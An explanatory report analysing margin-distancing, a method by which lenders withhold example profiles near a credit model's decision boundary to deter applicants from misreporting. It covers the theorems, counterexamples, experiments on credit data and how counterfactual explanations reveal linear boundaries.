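This condition leaves very few points to publish. With ten features, it requires an α of at least 0.9875, and only about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ of the sphere, or one input in 64 million, lies beyond that threshold. A lender that relied on this half of the theorem could use practically no real profiles as examples. It would do better to solve the formula in Theorem 1 for the α it needs, although the table shows that this doesn't leave many points either.

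The second half covers smaller thresholds. For any small number C₁, there is a constant C₂ such that Π(α) is at least 1 − C₁ whenever α is at most 1 − 1/√d and ψ is at least C₂/d^(1/4). With 10,000 features, 1 − 1/√d is 0.99. So if the lies are large enough, applicants remain nearly certain about the boundary for almost the entire range of α.

The required size depends on C₂, which the theorem does not specify. The constants chosen in the proof make C₂ at least 23. For r = 0.2, the condition on ψ then holds only with more than 170 million features, so this half of the theorem, as proved, does not apply to any ordinary credit model. But the effect it describes appears with far fewer features. With 100 features and α = 0.5, evaluating Theorem 1 directly gives a boundary certainty of about 0.92, even though the lender publishes only about one input in ten million.

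Applicants can be so sure, even though the version space contains models up to 30 degrees away from the true one, because most of a model's error is irrelevant to any given lie. In high dimensions, nearly all of a cap lies close to its rim, so a typical model in the version space is almost 30 degrees off. But it can be off in any of 99 independent directions, and only one of them matters for a given lie. A single coordinate of a random point on a high-dimensional sphere is approximately normal, with a standard deviation of one over the square root of the dimension. *Bounding distributional errors via density ratios* (2019) quotes a 1987 bound by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman under which this approximation changes any probability by at most 4.2 percentage points in 99 dimensions. In the plane of the lie, the typical model is therefore tilted by about 3.3 degrees. The best lie benefits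 the applicant under every model tilted by less than 5.7 degrees, which is about 92% of them.

The high-dimensional results also sit badly with the expectation of Yan and Zhang that few people are close to the boundary. On the sphere, a lie can cross the boundary from anywhere within an angle of ψ. For r = 0.2, that region contains 13% of inputs with two features, 25% with four, 44% with ten and 95% with a hundred. (Real data may of course be clustered away from the boundary, but then they do not fill the sphere evenly and the theorems don't apply.)

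These numbers are probably too pessimistic, because the theorems assume that the lender labels every input beyond α, which amounts to infinitely many examples. An explanation from k-medoid might contain a few dozen profiles, and with ten features these would rule out far fewer models than the full set does. The true version space would be much larger than the cap in Lemma 1, and applicants would usually be less certain. The proofs do not guarantee this, however, because the slicing argument works only if the version space is exactly a cap. With a finite set of profiles it is an irregular polytope, and the models added when the lender drops one more profile may well be ones under which the lie benefits the applicant.

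## When does withholding examples fail to protect the boundary?

The proof that boundary certainty never rises with α (Theorem 2) assumes that the inputs fill a sphere, the prior is uniform, and every boundary passes through the origin. Yan and Zhang drop these assumptions one at a time and construct a counterexample for each.

It helps to write down what happens to an applicant's gain when the lender withholds one more example. The version space takes in some new models. Let q be the share of the enlarged version space that they make up, and let g be the gain from the lie if only the new models were possible. Then

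new gain = (1 − q) × old gain + q × g.

The gain falls if g is below the old gain and rises if g is above it. Theorem 2 holds because, on the sphere, g never exceeds the old gain for the most tempting lie.

### Three counterexamples

Proposition 1 drops the assumption that the inputs fill a sphere. There are two features and only five possible profiles. The true boundary is the vertical axis, and the lender accepts everyone on it or to the right of it. The applicant considers every line through the origin equally likely. We can describe each line by its tilt in degrees from the true boundary, counting anticlockwise as positive. With the angles that Yan and Zhang use, the profiles are:

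| Profile | True label | Margin score | Tilts at which a model accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | accept | 10 | 15° or less |
| x₂ | accept | 10 | −45° or more |
| x₃ | accept | 5 | 11.25° or less |
| z₁ | accept | 0.19 | −22.5° or more |
| z₂ | reject | −0.19 | 22.5° or more |

Only z₁ and z₂ are within the manipulation radius of each other and have different labels, so the only lie that matters is z₂ reporting z₁.

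At α = 2.5, the lender releases x₁, x₂ and x₃. The tilt must then lie between −45° and 11.25°, a range of 56.25°. No model in this range accepts z₂. The models from −22.5° to 11.25°, a range of 33.75°, accept z₁. Boundary certainty is 33.75/56.25 = 0.600.

At α = 7.5, the lender withholds x₃ as well. The range now extends to 15° and is 60° wide, and the models that accept z₁ cover 37.5° of it. Boundary certainty is 37.5/60 = 0.625. If κ is 0.61, the extra caution has turned a safe release into an unsafe one. (The published proof has a misprint here. It lists only x₁ and x₂ as released at the lower threshold, but the calculation correctly uses all three.)

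Certainty rises because the new models, with tilts from 11.25° to 15°, all reject z₂ and accept z₁, so g is 1. Here the version space grows on only one side of the true model. On a full circle, a higher α adds models on both sides, all tilted too far for the best lie to work. The five profiles also differ in length, but five suitably spaced points on the unit circle produce the same effect, and any finite set of profiles has gaps of this kind.

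Proposition 2 returns to the sphere, with at least three features, but drops the uniform prior. By Lemma 1, the version space is a cap around the true weight vector, and raising α adds a ring to the cap's edge. Yan and Zhang take the boundary pair that straddles the true boundary evenly. Some models in the ring still label both points correctly, because a model can be tilted far in a direction that doesn't affect their labels. The prior is uniform inside the original cap, but in the ring it gives weight only to these models. The lie is beneficial under every newly admitted model, so g is again 1.

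With four features, r = 0.2 and α = 0.5, boundary certainty is 0.27. If the ring carries as much weight as the cap, withholding the ring's extra examples raises certainty to at least 0.5 × 0.27 + 0.5, or about 0.64. No real applicant would hold a prior so carefully arranged around the true model and one pair, but certainty rises whenever g is above 0.27, even if it is less than 1.

Proposition 3 drops the assumption that every boundary passes through the origin. The inputs fill the unit circle, and the applicant considers two families of lines, one through the centre of the circle and one through its topmost point. Each family gets half of the prior, spread evenly over all directions. The true boundary is the vertical line, which belongs to both families.

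A line through the topmost point can tilt only half as far as a line through the centre before it contradicts a released example. At every α, the lines through the top therefore make up one third of the version space. And however they tilt, all of them separate a person just to the left of the top from a person just to the right. Using the angles φ = arcsin α and ψ = 2 arcsin(r/2) from Theorem 1, this gives

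Π(α) = 1/3 + 2/3 × ψ/(2φ), as long as ψ ≤ 2φ.

Boundary certainty falls as α rises, so binary search would work, but it never gets down to 1/3. For r = 0.2, it is 0.46 at α = 0.5, compared with 0.19 when all lines pass through the centre, and it approaches 0.38 as α approaches 1. A lender therefore cannot deter applicants whose κ is 0.25 with any α. In effect, the applicants suspect that a particular point lies exactly on the cutoff, and no example far from the boundary can rule this out.

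Yan and Zhang describe these results as worst-case, and their curves for real credit data, though irregular, mostly slope downwards.

### What the selection rule gives away

The discussion so far has assumed that applicants don't consider why the lender released these examples and not others. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* makes a similar assumption. Its applicants restrict their prior to the set of models that the organisation announces, without considering why it chose that set.

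An applicant who does ask can sometimes find the boundary exactly. Yan and Zhang do not discuss this problem. The derivations below are original to this report, and no referee has checked them.

If the lender with the €10,000 cutoff has a dense set of profiles and withholds all those within €6,000 of the cutoff, the nearest released profiles have debts of €4,000 (accepted) and €16,000 (rejected). As in the earlier example, this gap is just wide enough to deter a borrower who can hide €3,000 and has a κ of 0.25, so if he owes €12,000 and goes by the labels alone, he stays honest.

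If he knows that the lender withheld profiles up to the same distance α on either side of the cutoff c, he can work out c exactly. The nearest released profiles are at c − α and c + α, so their average is c, and he doesn't need to know α. He averages €4,000 and €16,000 to get €10,000, then reports a debt of €9,900. His gain is now 1.

The same thing happens on the sphere. The released acceptances form a cap centred on the true weight vector w\*. When an applicant averages them, the sideways components cancel, and the average points towards w\* for every α. A finite sample works nearly as well. With four features and r = 0.2, Theorem 1 sets α at about 0.54 to limit certainty to 0.25. Suppose the lender publishes 50 random acceptances and 50 random rejections from beyond that threshold. The applicant can reverse the signs of the rejections and average all 100 profiles. In the plane of any given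 lie, the typical error of this average is about 3 degrees. The best lie works if the error is less than 5.7 degrees, so the applicant can be about 94% sure that it will work.

Existing software can also estimate the boundary from the remaining examples. A support vector machine, a standard algorithm, places a linear boundary in the middle of the widest gap it can find between two groups of examples. Margin-distancing creates such a gap, with the true boundary in the middle.

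*Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) analyses a similar weakness in systems that answer queries and may refuse a fixed share of them. Refusing the queries closest to the boundary works well against somebody who knows the model and wants a confirmed acceptance near the cutoff. It backfires against somebody who knows the refusal rule but not the model, because every refusal reveals that the boundary is nearby. If refusals are random, the number of queries needed to copy the model with an error rate of ε grows like d/ε for the data least favourable to the copier, where d is the VC dimension. If refusals cluster at the boundary, the number grows only like d × log(1/ε). For an error rate of 1%, the factor multiplying d falls from 100 to about 5.

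This difference disappears for a single cutoff, as Gaikwad notes, because someone who can choose their queries can find the cutoff by binary search under any refusal rule. In Yan and Zhang's setting, applicants cannot query the model, but a gap in a dense set of published examples shows them at once where every refusal would be.

### Can a lender stop people from reading the gap?

Economists worked out in the early 1980s that buyers should assume the worst about whatever a seller leaves unsaid, so the seller might as well tell them everything. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a box that holds up to 100 apples, who can be vague about the number but cannot lie. If he says there are at least six, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least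 seven" and charged more.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who can conceal data about his product but not falsify it. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and the salesman discloses everything relevant. If the buyer can take in only a few pieces of data, the salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one shown.

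Unlike the apple seller, who wants buyers to believe in a high number, a lender wants applicants to be unsure of the cutoff. It gains nothing by making them think the cutoff is high or low, so they have no worst case to assume. But Grossman also points out that a vague statement reveals the truth if only one type of seller would have made it. With a symmetric threshold and dense examples, each cutoff produces a different published set, so applicants can infer the cutoff from the set.

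The lender could use a different threshold for each label, so that the boundary is no longer in the middle of the gap. Yan and Zhang in effect do this in their experiments by removing the same percentage of acceptances and rejections. This offers little protection against someone who knows the method. Suppose credit ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the cutoff is 0.3, and the lender removes the closest 20% of each group. The nearest released profiles are then at 0.24 and 0.44, and their midpoint, 0.34, is not the cutoff. But because the ratings span a range of 1, the gap's width of 0.20 reveals that 20% of each group was removed. The released rejections therefore cover 80% of the range below the cutoff, so the cutoff is 0.24/0.8 = 0.3. On the sphere, unequal thresholds do not help at all, because the released acceptances still have w\* at their centre.

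Choosing α at random doesn't help if the lender uses the same α on both sides, because the real cutoff is still the midpoint of the gap. The lender has to randomise the gap's position, for example by drawing a decoy cutoff at random from within α of the real one and withholding everything within α of the decoy. The published labels are still true and the gap is still 2α wide, but the real cutoff is now equally likely to be anywhere in it, even to an applicant who knows the whole procedure, provided they started with a uniform prior. Boundary certainty is then r/(2α), the value given by the original model. On the sphere, the lender can draw a decoy weight vector uniformly from within the angle φ of w\*, and boundary certainty is then at most the value in Theorem 1.

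The lecture slides *Query Auditing* describe the same problem in databases, where refusing to answer a query can itself reveal sensitive data. They present "simulatable" auditors as a solution. These auditors decide whether to refuse using only what the questioner already knows, so the refusal reveals nothing new. A decoy works in a similar way because, once the lender has drawn it, the lender decides which profiles to withhold without using the real boundary.

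The lender must keep the same decoy as long as it keeps the same model. If it draws a new decoy every year, applicants can narrow down where the boundary lies by finding where the gaps overlap. After k publications, the overlap averages only 2/(k + 1) of the original gap's width, or a third after five.

The lender must also keep the draw secret, because in margin-distancing the classifier is fixed and the lender relies on ambiguity alone. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) finds that a decision-maker who chooses the classifier itself and uses randomness can do better by making its random choices fully transparent, because it can then steer how people respond.

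Real explanations may contain so few profiles that there are wide gaps everywhere. These gaps do protect the boundary, but the filter adds no protection. For example, if n profiles are scattered at random between 0 and 1, and the lender drops those within α of the cutoff, an applicant who knows α can move both edges of the gap inwards by α. The remaining gap is on average as wide as it would have been without the filter. In either case, the average gain from the most promising lie is about 1 − e^(−nr). With r = 0.05, this is 63% for 20 profiles and 22% for five.

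The remaining option is to hide the filter's existence. Milgrom's full-disclosure result assumes that the buyer can detect any withholding. With few profiles, an applicant can't tell whether the lender withheld a borderline case or never had one. But the filter is hard to keep secret. According to *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025), the earliest work on strategic classification assumed that people know the whole classifier, because information leaks even from systems designed to obscure it. A selection rule fits in one sentence, so it would presumably leak more easily than a set of weights.

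### Other assumptions behind the guarantee

Even if applicants ignore the selection rule, the lender has to know their prior. Suppose the man who owes €12,000 thinks that lenders like round numbers. He puts half of his belief on a cutoff of €10,000 and spreads the other half evenly over the gap from €4,000 to €16,000. Reporting €9,000 now gains him 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, instead of the 0.25 the lender expected. Widening the gap would barely help, because half of his belief would stay on €10,000.

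The lender also has to know the manipulation radius r and use the same one for everyone, but how hard it is to lie, which sets the radius, varies from person to person. The gap that limited an employee's gain to 0.25 lets a self-employed borrower who can hide €6,000 gain 0.5. To deter both, the lender must set r for the most capable liar it expects, but its records will mostly be of liars it has caught, who may not be the most capable.

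Yan and Zhang assume that few people are near the boundary, reasoning that a lender with well-chosen features and a good model will rarely find two people within r of each other with opposite labels. If this assumption is wrong, the limit on boundary certainty still holds, and only transparency is reduced.

Finally, the model assumes that applicants learn nothing from one another. But every lending decision is a labelled example, and many concern people inside the gap. Suppose k applicants with random debts between €4,000 and €16,000 share their results, and the cutoff could be anywhere in that range. On average, this leaves 2/(k + 2) of the gap, so six applicants are enough to reduce it from €12,000 to €3,000. A lie of €3,000 can then be certain to succeed. A group that can choose who applies needs only two decisions, the first for a person who owes €10,000 and the second for a person who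 owes €7,000 or €13,000, depending on the first result.

The OpenSCHUFA volunteers pooled their data in much the same way. A lender can leave borderline cases out of its explanations, but it still has to tell borderline applicants whether they got the loan.

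## What did the tests on credit data find?

The proof that withholding examples always helps covers only an idealised sphere, and the counterexamples use inputs and beliefs chosen to make withholding fail. Yan and Zhang therefore tested margin-distancing on two sets of real credit records. Withholding a small share of the examples often made applicants much less certain about the boundary. But the share needed depended heavily on how large a lie applicants could tell, and for neural networks the protection also depended on applicants not knowing how the lender had trained its model.

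### How the experiments worked

Each experiment began with a trained model and a full set of examples from k-medoid or MMD-critic. Yan and Zhang then withheld the examples closest to the boundary, from none up to 75% of the set. At each level they sampled models that fit the remaining labels and estimated the gain from lying across each boundary pair.

They summarised these gains in three ways: the worst-pair figure, which is boundary certainty, Π(α); the average over the 5% of pairs with the largest gains; and the average over all pairs. The lender can tell only from the worst-pair figure whether it has deterred everybody. The overall average understates the temptation even for a typical applicant, because someone who lies will pick their best lie, not a random one.

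The linear model was a logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability, trained on the Credit Card Default data that Yeh and Lien published in 2009. It used only features that people can change, so it excluded age and marital status. Applicants had a uniform prior.

Yan and Zhang used a random walk called the John walk to draw models from the flat-walled version space of a linear model. The walk starts at one weight vector inside the region and repeatedly proposes a jump to a random nearby point. It draws each jump from an ellipsoid fitted to the space around its current position, so it takes long steps where there is room and short ones towards a nearby wall. If a jump would land outside the region, the walk stays where it is. It also rejects some other jumps so that, in the long run, it spends equal time in equal volumes. After enough jumps, its position is close to a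 uniform draw from the version space, wherever it started. According to Yan and Zhang, this takes on the order of d² jumps, where d is the number of features. They repeated the sampling 16 times for each set of examples.

The boundary pairs in this experiment were pairs of profiles from the data. A real applicant could report any figures within reach, not just those in someone else's profile, and so may gain more by lying than the worst pair in the data suggests.

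### The linear model

The appendix does not list boundary certainty at each level directly. It gives ten target values for each manipulation radius r, with the smallest share of examples that Yan and Zhang had to withhold to reach each one. From this we can work out a range for the worst-pair figure:

| Examples withheld | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | above 0.122 | above 0.41 | above 0.86 |
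| 5% | 0.084 to 0.094 | 0.22 to 0.26 | 0.31 to 0.39 |
| 10% | 0.036 or less | 0.071 to 0.11 | 0.23 to 0.31 |

Withholding the first few examples lowers boundary certainty the most. At r = 0.3, withholding 5% cuts it by more than half. After that it falls slowly, and the lender has to withhold 25% to get below 0.23 and 65% to get below 0.16.

Suppose applicants will lie for a gain of more than 10 percentage points, so κ is 0.1. At r = 0.1 the lender can withhold 5% of its examples and publish the rest. At r = 0.2 it needs to withhold 10% or 15%. At r = 0.3 it needs to withhold at least 65%, and possibly no amount is enough. So a lender that doesn't know whether its applicants can manage a lie of 0.1 or 0.3 has little idea how much to withhold. Yan and Zhang do not translate these distances into money, so it is hard to say which value of r describes a real borrower.

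Much of the withholding is needed only to protect against the worst pair. At r = 0.3 with 10% withheld, the average gain is between 0.075 and 0.106 over all pairs, and between 0.17 and 0.23 over the top 5%. A lender that tolerates a few successful lies could publish far more than one that wants to prevent every lie.

These results are much better for the lender than the sphere calculations. At r = 0.2 and κ = 0.25, the lender can keep 90% of its examples here, whereas in the sphere calculations with ten features it could publish only about 1% of all inputs. One likely reason is that k-medoid releases far fewer examples than the sphere calculations assume. The comparison is rough because the credit profiles do not all have length one, so a lie of 0.2 may not mean the same thing in both settings.

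### How binary search overshot

Yan and Zhang tested how large binary search's errors are when certainty does not fall steadily. They ran the search for each of their targets and compared the answer with the best share, which they found by going through all levels from the lowest up. The table, calculated from the appendix tables, gives the average overshoot in percentage points over ten targets, with the largest in brackets.

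| Measure of certainty | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst pair | 7 (35) | 9 (55) | 0 (0) |
| Top 5% of pairs | 7 (35) | 8 (50) | 0 (0) |
| All pairs | 9.5 (35) | 9 (55) | 1 (10) |

The summary in the paper's main text differs from the appendix in five of these nine cases. For instance, the main text gives an average of 11 points for the worst pair at r = 0.2, but the ten entries in the appendix average 9. For the average over all pairs at r = 0.3, the main text reports no overshoot, while the appendix contains one of 10 points. The discrepancies are small and don't change the overall findings.

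Binary search found the best share to withhold for 76 of the 90 targets. The 14 failures were all at the lowest targets, which are the ones a lender needs if its applicants will lie for a small gain. In the worst case, with r = 0.2 and a target of 0.071, withholding 15% was enough, but binary search returned 70%.

The next target up, 0.11, shows what went wrong. Withholding 10% was enough, but binary search ended at 45%. To get there, it must have tested some level between 15% and 45% and found certainty above 0.11, even though certainty at 15% was no higher than 0.071. A lender that had started at 15% and moved to that level to be on the safe side would have raised boundary certainty by at least half while publishing fewer examples. (Some of this may be sampling error, since a maximum over many estimated gains is sensitive to a single bad estimate.)

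The lender could avoid the problem by testing small amounts first, which Yan and Zhang suggest for cases where certainty levels out quickly. In this experiment, that would have required hardly any extra tests. The appendix entries are all multiples of five, so there were apparently 16 levels from 0 to 75%, and binary search needs four tests to choose among them. Testing upward from zero also reaches 15% in four tests. Binary search needs far fewer tests only if there are many more levels, or if the answer is a large share, as it is for the lowest target at r = 0.3.

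### Neural networks and the secrecy of training settings

Yan and Zhang tested neural networks with one or two hidden layers between the input and the output, using the Give Me Some Credit data from Kaggle. A network's weights affect its labels in a nonlinear way, so the released examples no longer define a region with flat sides, and the John walk doesn't apply.

They instead trained networks on the released examples, starting each network from different random weights, a procedure that D'Amour and colleagues used in 2020. They trained 100 networks for each set of examples and repeated the whole process four times.

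Training is more likely to produce some of the networks that fit the examples than others, so it does not draw uniformly from the version space. It starts at a random point and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, which tends to lead to certain kinds of solution and may never reach others that fit the examples just as well. This could model applicants' beliefs better than a uniform draw would, because the lender trained its network too, and a sensible applicant would expect it to be one that training tends to produce. But the estimate of boundary certainty now depends on how applicants train their own networks.

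In the first version of the experiment, Yan and Zhang varied only the starting weights. Every applicant knew the lender's other training settings (its hyperparameters), such as the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step. The 100 networks were very similar and mostly gave the boundary points the same labels. All three measures of certainty were very high.

The largest gains from lying were high even though the networks' labels at the boundary agreed poorly, on average, with those of the lender's model. When the networks are nearly identical, almost all of them accept a given profile or almost all reject it, so for most pairs the gain from lying is close to 0 or close to 1. The lender is vulnerable if even a few boundary pairs exist where nearly all the networks reject the true profile and accept the false one, and the lender's model does the same. Yan and Zhang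 found a small fraction of points on which most networks agreed with the lender's model, and they conclude that the most tempting lies are hard to prevent if applicants know the full training settings.

They then argued that applicants would not normally know these settings, citing a 2020 study of model extraction by Jagielski and colleagues. In the second version, they also varied each network's learning rate, momentum (how much each step carries over from earlier ones), batch size (how many examples the network sees before each adjustment) and the strength of its penalty on large weights. They drew each setting uniformly at random from a range that contained the lender's value. The resulting networks disagreed more often about the boundary points, and withholding examples now lowered all three measures.

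So the lender also has to keep its training settings secret, and its estimate of the protection depends on its guess about what applicants know. If it assumes that applicants consider a wide range of settings, the networks will vary more and certainty will tend to be lower. A lender could convince itself this way that a small α is enough. If a data scientist then left the company and published the settings, applicants would be in the same position as in the first version of the experiment, even though the lender had released no new examples.

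One hundred networks is also a small sample. The textbook calculation that gave 13,000 draws for a list of 1,000 profiles guarantees only that, with 100 draws, every estimated gain is within about 0.46 of its true value. Typical errors are much smaller than this worst-case bound. For a single pair with a true gain of 0.25, where the lie never hurts, the standard error is about 0.04. The worst-pair figure is the highest of many such estimates, so it will tend to be too high, which is the safer direction for an error.

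### More examples, other methods and larger networks

An applicant might try to learn more from the examples by assuming that similar profiles get the same label. Yan and Zhang simulated this by adding random points near each released example and giving them its label, but this made little difference. They also gave the networks the true label of every profile beyond the threshold, as if applicants had extrapolated perfectly from the examples, and this raised certainty.

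Some of the protection therefore seems to come from how few examples k-medoid selects, not from the gap around the boundary. That protection weakens as applicants collect more labelled cases, even if none is close to the boundary.

With k-medoid examples and unknown training settings, the worst-pair curve was jagged in places, but the two averages fell steadily as the lender withheld more. Binary search found the best share at every target, partly because certainty differed so much between withholding the least and withholding the most that small irregularities did not affect the result.

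With MMD-critic, certainty also fell almost steadily, but more slowly than with k-medoid. Yan and Zhang point out that testing small amounts first may therefore work for k-medoid but fail for MMD-critic. A lender that changes its explanation method has to estimate boundary certainty again, even if its model and applicants stay the same.

Adding a second hidden layer left the general shape of the curves unchanged but raised certainty throughout, with both explanation methods. This is a little surprising because a larger network can represent more functions, so one might expect more of them to fit the examples and leave applicants less sure. One possible explanation is that the sample contains only networks that training reaches, and the two-layer networks among these may have been more alike than those in the full version space. The experiment can't confirm this, because the lender's own model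 changed too, and with it the set of boundary pairs.

### Who loses explanations

Withholding examples near the boundary most affects applicants who are near it themselves, because they lose the examples that resemble them. Applicants far from the boundary lose almost nothing. If one group is more often near the boundary, its members lose more on average.

Suppose 200 of a lender's 1,000 applicants belong to a minority, and 100 applicants are in the region where the lender withholds examples. If 40 of those 100 belong to the minority, then 20% of the minority have no example close to their profile, compared with 7.5% of everybody else. Removing equal percentages of accepted and rejected examples does not correct this difference.

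Yan and Zhang looked for such an imbalance by plotting the racial composition of the points within 0.03 of the boundary for a logistic regression and a support vector machine. They report "some disproportionate effect" for both models and conclude that lenders need to take it into account when they release explanations.

The evidence for this is thin. It comes from one threshold and two linear models, and the paper does not name the data set behind the plots or test whether chance could account for the differences. The plots show who is near the boundary, which can differ from whose examples the lender withholds. With k-medoid, one profile can represent a cluster of people from several groups, so a group could be common near the boundary and still lose few published profiles. Nobody measured whether the people affected understood the model less well. The concern is reasonable on general grounds,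 but the experiment provides little evidence of how large the effect would be at a real lender.

### Later tests

A limited search found no replication of these experiments. Yan and Zhang calculated the expected gain from lying, but they did not simulate applicants changing their profiles or use human participants. Some later studies do simulate how people respond when they know only part of a model.

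In *Strategic classification*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, Visy (2025) compares simulated people who know the whole model with others who receive explanations or no information. The explanations include LIME, which approximates a model around one person's profile with a simpler one. The tests use artificial data and loan data, with linear models, neural networks and two other kinds of nonlinear classifier. Decision-makers tended to do worse when people had more information, which supports the worry behind margin-distancing. But people tended to put more effort into changing their features when they had less information. Visy also cites earlier work by Ghalme and colleagues, in which people who had to guess the model from a few labelled examples put effort into changes that achieved nothing or led to a worse decision.

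This casts doubt on the assumption that uncertain applicants stay honest. An applicant who trusts a rough guess instead of weighing the odds may make a larger change than necessary, just to be safe, or change the wrong thing. Neither study tests which behaviour is more common among real borrowers.

*Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* uses German credit data and simulates how applicants respond to explanations. A neural network generates 10,000 artificial records resembling the real ones, 9,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. The simulated applicants receive counterfactual explanations and change their features to raise their predicted score. A logistic regression fitted to the original data then determines whether each person's true outcome has also changed, since a change such as paying off a debt can make someone a better risk. The study evaluates the lender's model on the 1,000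 test applicants after they respond. This measure is closer to what a lender cares about than certainty about the boundary, but the study tests a different method, which relies on the counterfactual explanations that margin-distancing excludes.

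## Do counterfactual explanations reveal the boundary, and does a margin prevent it?

Yan and Zhang exclude counterfactuals because releasing a boundary point raises boundary certainty to 1. Releasing robust counterfactuals instead would barely help for a linear model, because the direction of the recommended change reveals as much as its end point.

In Yan and Zhang's model, people learn only from labels, so whether certainty rises to 1 depends on how far they can misreport their figures. The rejected woman from the first example, who earns €20,000 and owes €15,000, is €4,000 away from her closest counterfactual, an income of €22,400 with a debt of €11,800. If she can misreport by more than that, she can swap a profile that certainly fails for one that certainly passes, a gain of 1. If she can misreport by only €3,000, she can't reach the counterfactual, and she can't tell from the two labels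 where between the profiles the decision flips. But she also knows that the counterfactual is the closest profile the lender would accept, and from that she can work out the whole boundary.

### What one answer gives away

Her counterfactual raises her income by €2,400 and lowers her debt by €3,200. These changes are in the ratio 3 to −4, the same as the weights in the lender's formula, 3 × income − 4 × debt − 2, because the shortest path to a straight boundary is perpendicular to it, and so is the weight vector. To find the constant, she calculates 3 × income − 4 × debt at the counterfactual, in tens of thousands of euros, and gets 3 × 2.24 − 4 × 1.18 = 2. The lender therefore accepts anyone for whom 3 × income − 4 × debt is at least 2.

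In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) use the same fact for a better purpose, auditing. An auditor needs only one counterfactual to check whether a linear classifier depends on a particular feature, such as a postcode. If the step from the input to the counterfactual leaves the feature unchanged, the feature's weight is zero. Without explanations, learning a linear classifier to within an error of ε takes on the order of d × log(1/ε) labels, where d is the number of features.

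Now suppose the lender adds a margin of €1,000 and tells her to aim for an income of €23,000 and a debt of €11,000. The step is now +€3,000 and −€4,000, which is longer but has the same ratio. If she knows the margin, she goes back €1,000 along the step and arrives at €22,400 and €11,800 again. In general, if she is a distance t from the boundary and the margin is ρ, the lender's answer is

x′ = x + (t + ρ) × w/‖w‖,

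where w is the weight vector. The direction of x′ − x does not depend on ρ at all.

A margin of at least r, the manipulation radius, puts every rejected person's counterfactual out of reach, so nobody can copy the profile in their letter. But they don't need to copy it if they can calculate a nearer one that also passes.

Released profiles reveal the direction much more slowly. In the earlier example with four features, averaging 100 of them still gave a typical error of about 3 degrees, whereas a single Euclidean counterfactual gives the direction exactly.

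### Does a known margin double the work?

*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) seems more encouraging. It concludes that robust counterfactuals add a layer of privacy, because somebody who wants to recover a linear model may need twice as many queries. However, most of the apparent protection comes from how it counts queries.

The analysis covers three kinds of query. A factual query returns the label of a profile. A counterfactual query returns the closest point with the other label. A robust counterfactual query returns the closest point for which every profile within a radius ρ also has the other label, so a ball of radius ρ around the answer just touches the boundary. The attacker knows ρ and how the lender measures distance, and can query any real-valued profile. Counterfactuals can change any feature, and each one returned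 is exactly the closest point that meets the query's condition.

The count depends on the norm, which is the rule for measuring the length of the step. The Euclidean norm is smooth. The ℓ₁ norm, which adds up the sizes of the changes, and the ℓ∞ norm, which takes the largest change, both have corners. Otto and colleagues prove that these numbers of queries are enough to recover the boundary when there are p features:

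| Norm for the step | Ordinary counterfactuals | Robust counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 1 | 1, plus 1 label |
| With corners | p + 1 | p + 1, plus p + 1 labels |

With a smooth norm, only one set of relative weights makes a given step the shortest, so the attacker can calculate them from a single answer. If the norm is smooth but not Euclidean, the step isn't parallel to the weight vector, but a simple formula converts one into the other. With a norm that has corners, many sets of weights give the same shortest step. Under ℓ₁, the lender would tell the woman to cut her debt to €10,000 and leave her income alone. She learns one point on the boundary and can tell that a euro of debt matters at least as much as a euro of income, but not how much more.

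If a second applicant earns €30,000 and owes €20,000, his ℓ₁ counterfactual is a debt of €17,500. The boundary passes through both applicants' counterfactuals, so the highest acceptable debt rises by €7,500 for every €10,000 of income. Two counterfactuals were enough to find the boundary here, although the theorem gives an upper bound of three.

The table requires extra labels for robust counterfactuals because these do not lie on the boundary, and Otto and colleagues use the label to decide on which side of the answer the boundary is. For a smooth norm they don't need it. The boundary is always between the person and the answer, at a known distance from the answer, whichever label the person started with. Their Theorem 17 obscures this with a sign error. It takes â, the gradient of the norm along the step, as the weight vector, and computes the constant as

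b̂ = â·x′ + q × ρ‖â‖\*,

where q is −1 for a rejected person and +1 for an accepted one. (‖â‖\* is the dual norm that belongs to the safety ball, which for a Euclidean ball is ordinary length.) For an accepted person, â points in the opposite direction to the true weights, so the correction needs a minus sign as well. The formula b̂ = â·x′ − ρ‖â‖\* is right in both cases and contains no label.

An attacker still needs one label to learn which side of the boundary the lender accepts, but the same is true of ordinary counterfactuals. Otto and colleagues acknowledge that, for smooth norms, recovering the complete classifier takes the same number of queries either way. This agrees with the Euclidean geometry above, where the attacker needs one answer and one label with or without a known margin.

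For norms with corners, the extra labels are usually unnecessary too. Unless several counterfactuals are equally short, the steps for rejected people all point one way and the steps for accepted people all point the opposite way, so the directions separate people into two groups. In practice, a rejected borrower generally knows that the lender rejected her without making a query. If the lender explains only rejections, anyone who receives a counterfactual must have been rejected, so no query is needed to learn the label.

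The larger number of queries for ℓ₁ doesn't protect the lender against gaming either. A cheat needs to know only the part of the boundary near his own profile, whereas copying the model requires learning all of it. The woman's first ℓ₁ answer already gives the exact cutoff for everyone who earns €20,000. If the lender adds a Euclidean safety radius of €1,000, it tells her to reduce her debt to €8,750 instead. She doesn't know the exact slope of the boundary, but she can work out that the cutoff lies between €9,750 and about €10,160. A man with the same income who owes €12,000 and can hide €3,000 can then report €9,000, knowing that this is below the cutoff.

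The assumption that every feature can change matters in a similar way. If the lender's counterfactuals never alter a person's age, the Euclidean step shows only the relative weights of the other features, so an outsider can't recover the full model from one answer. This doesn't hinder an applicant who wants to cheat, because he only needs to know the cutoff for people his age.

### Secret and random margins

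Otto and colleagues assume a known radius and give no count for an unknown one. The simplest cases are easy to work out with elementary geometry, but the calculations here do not come from a published proof.

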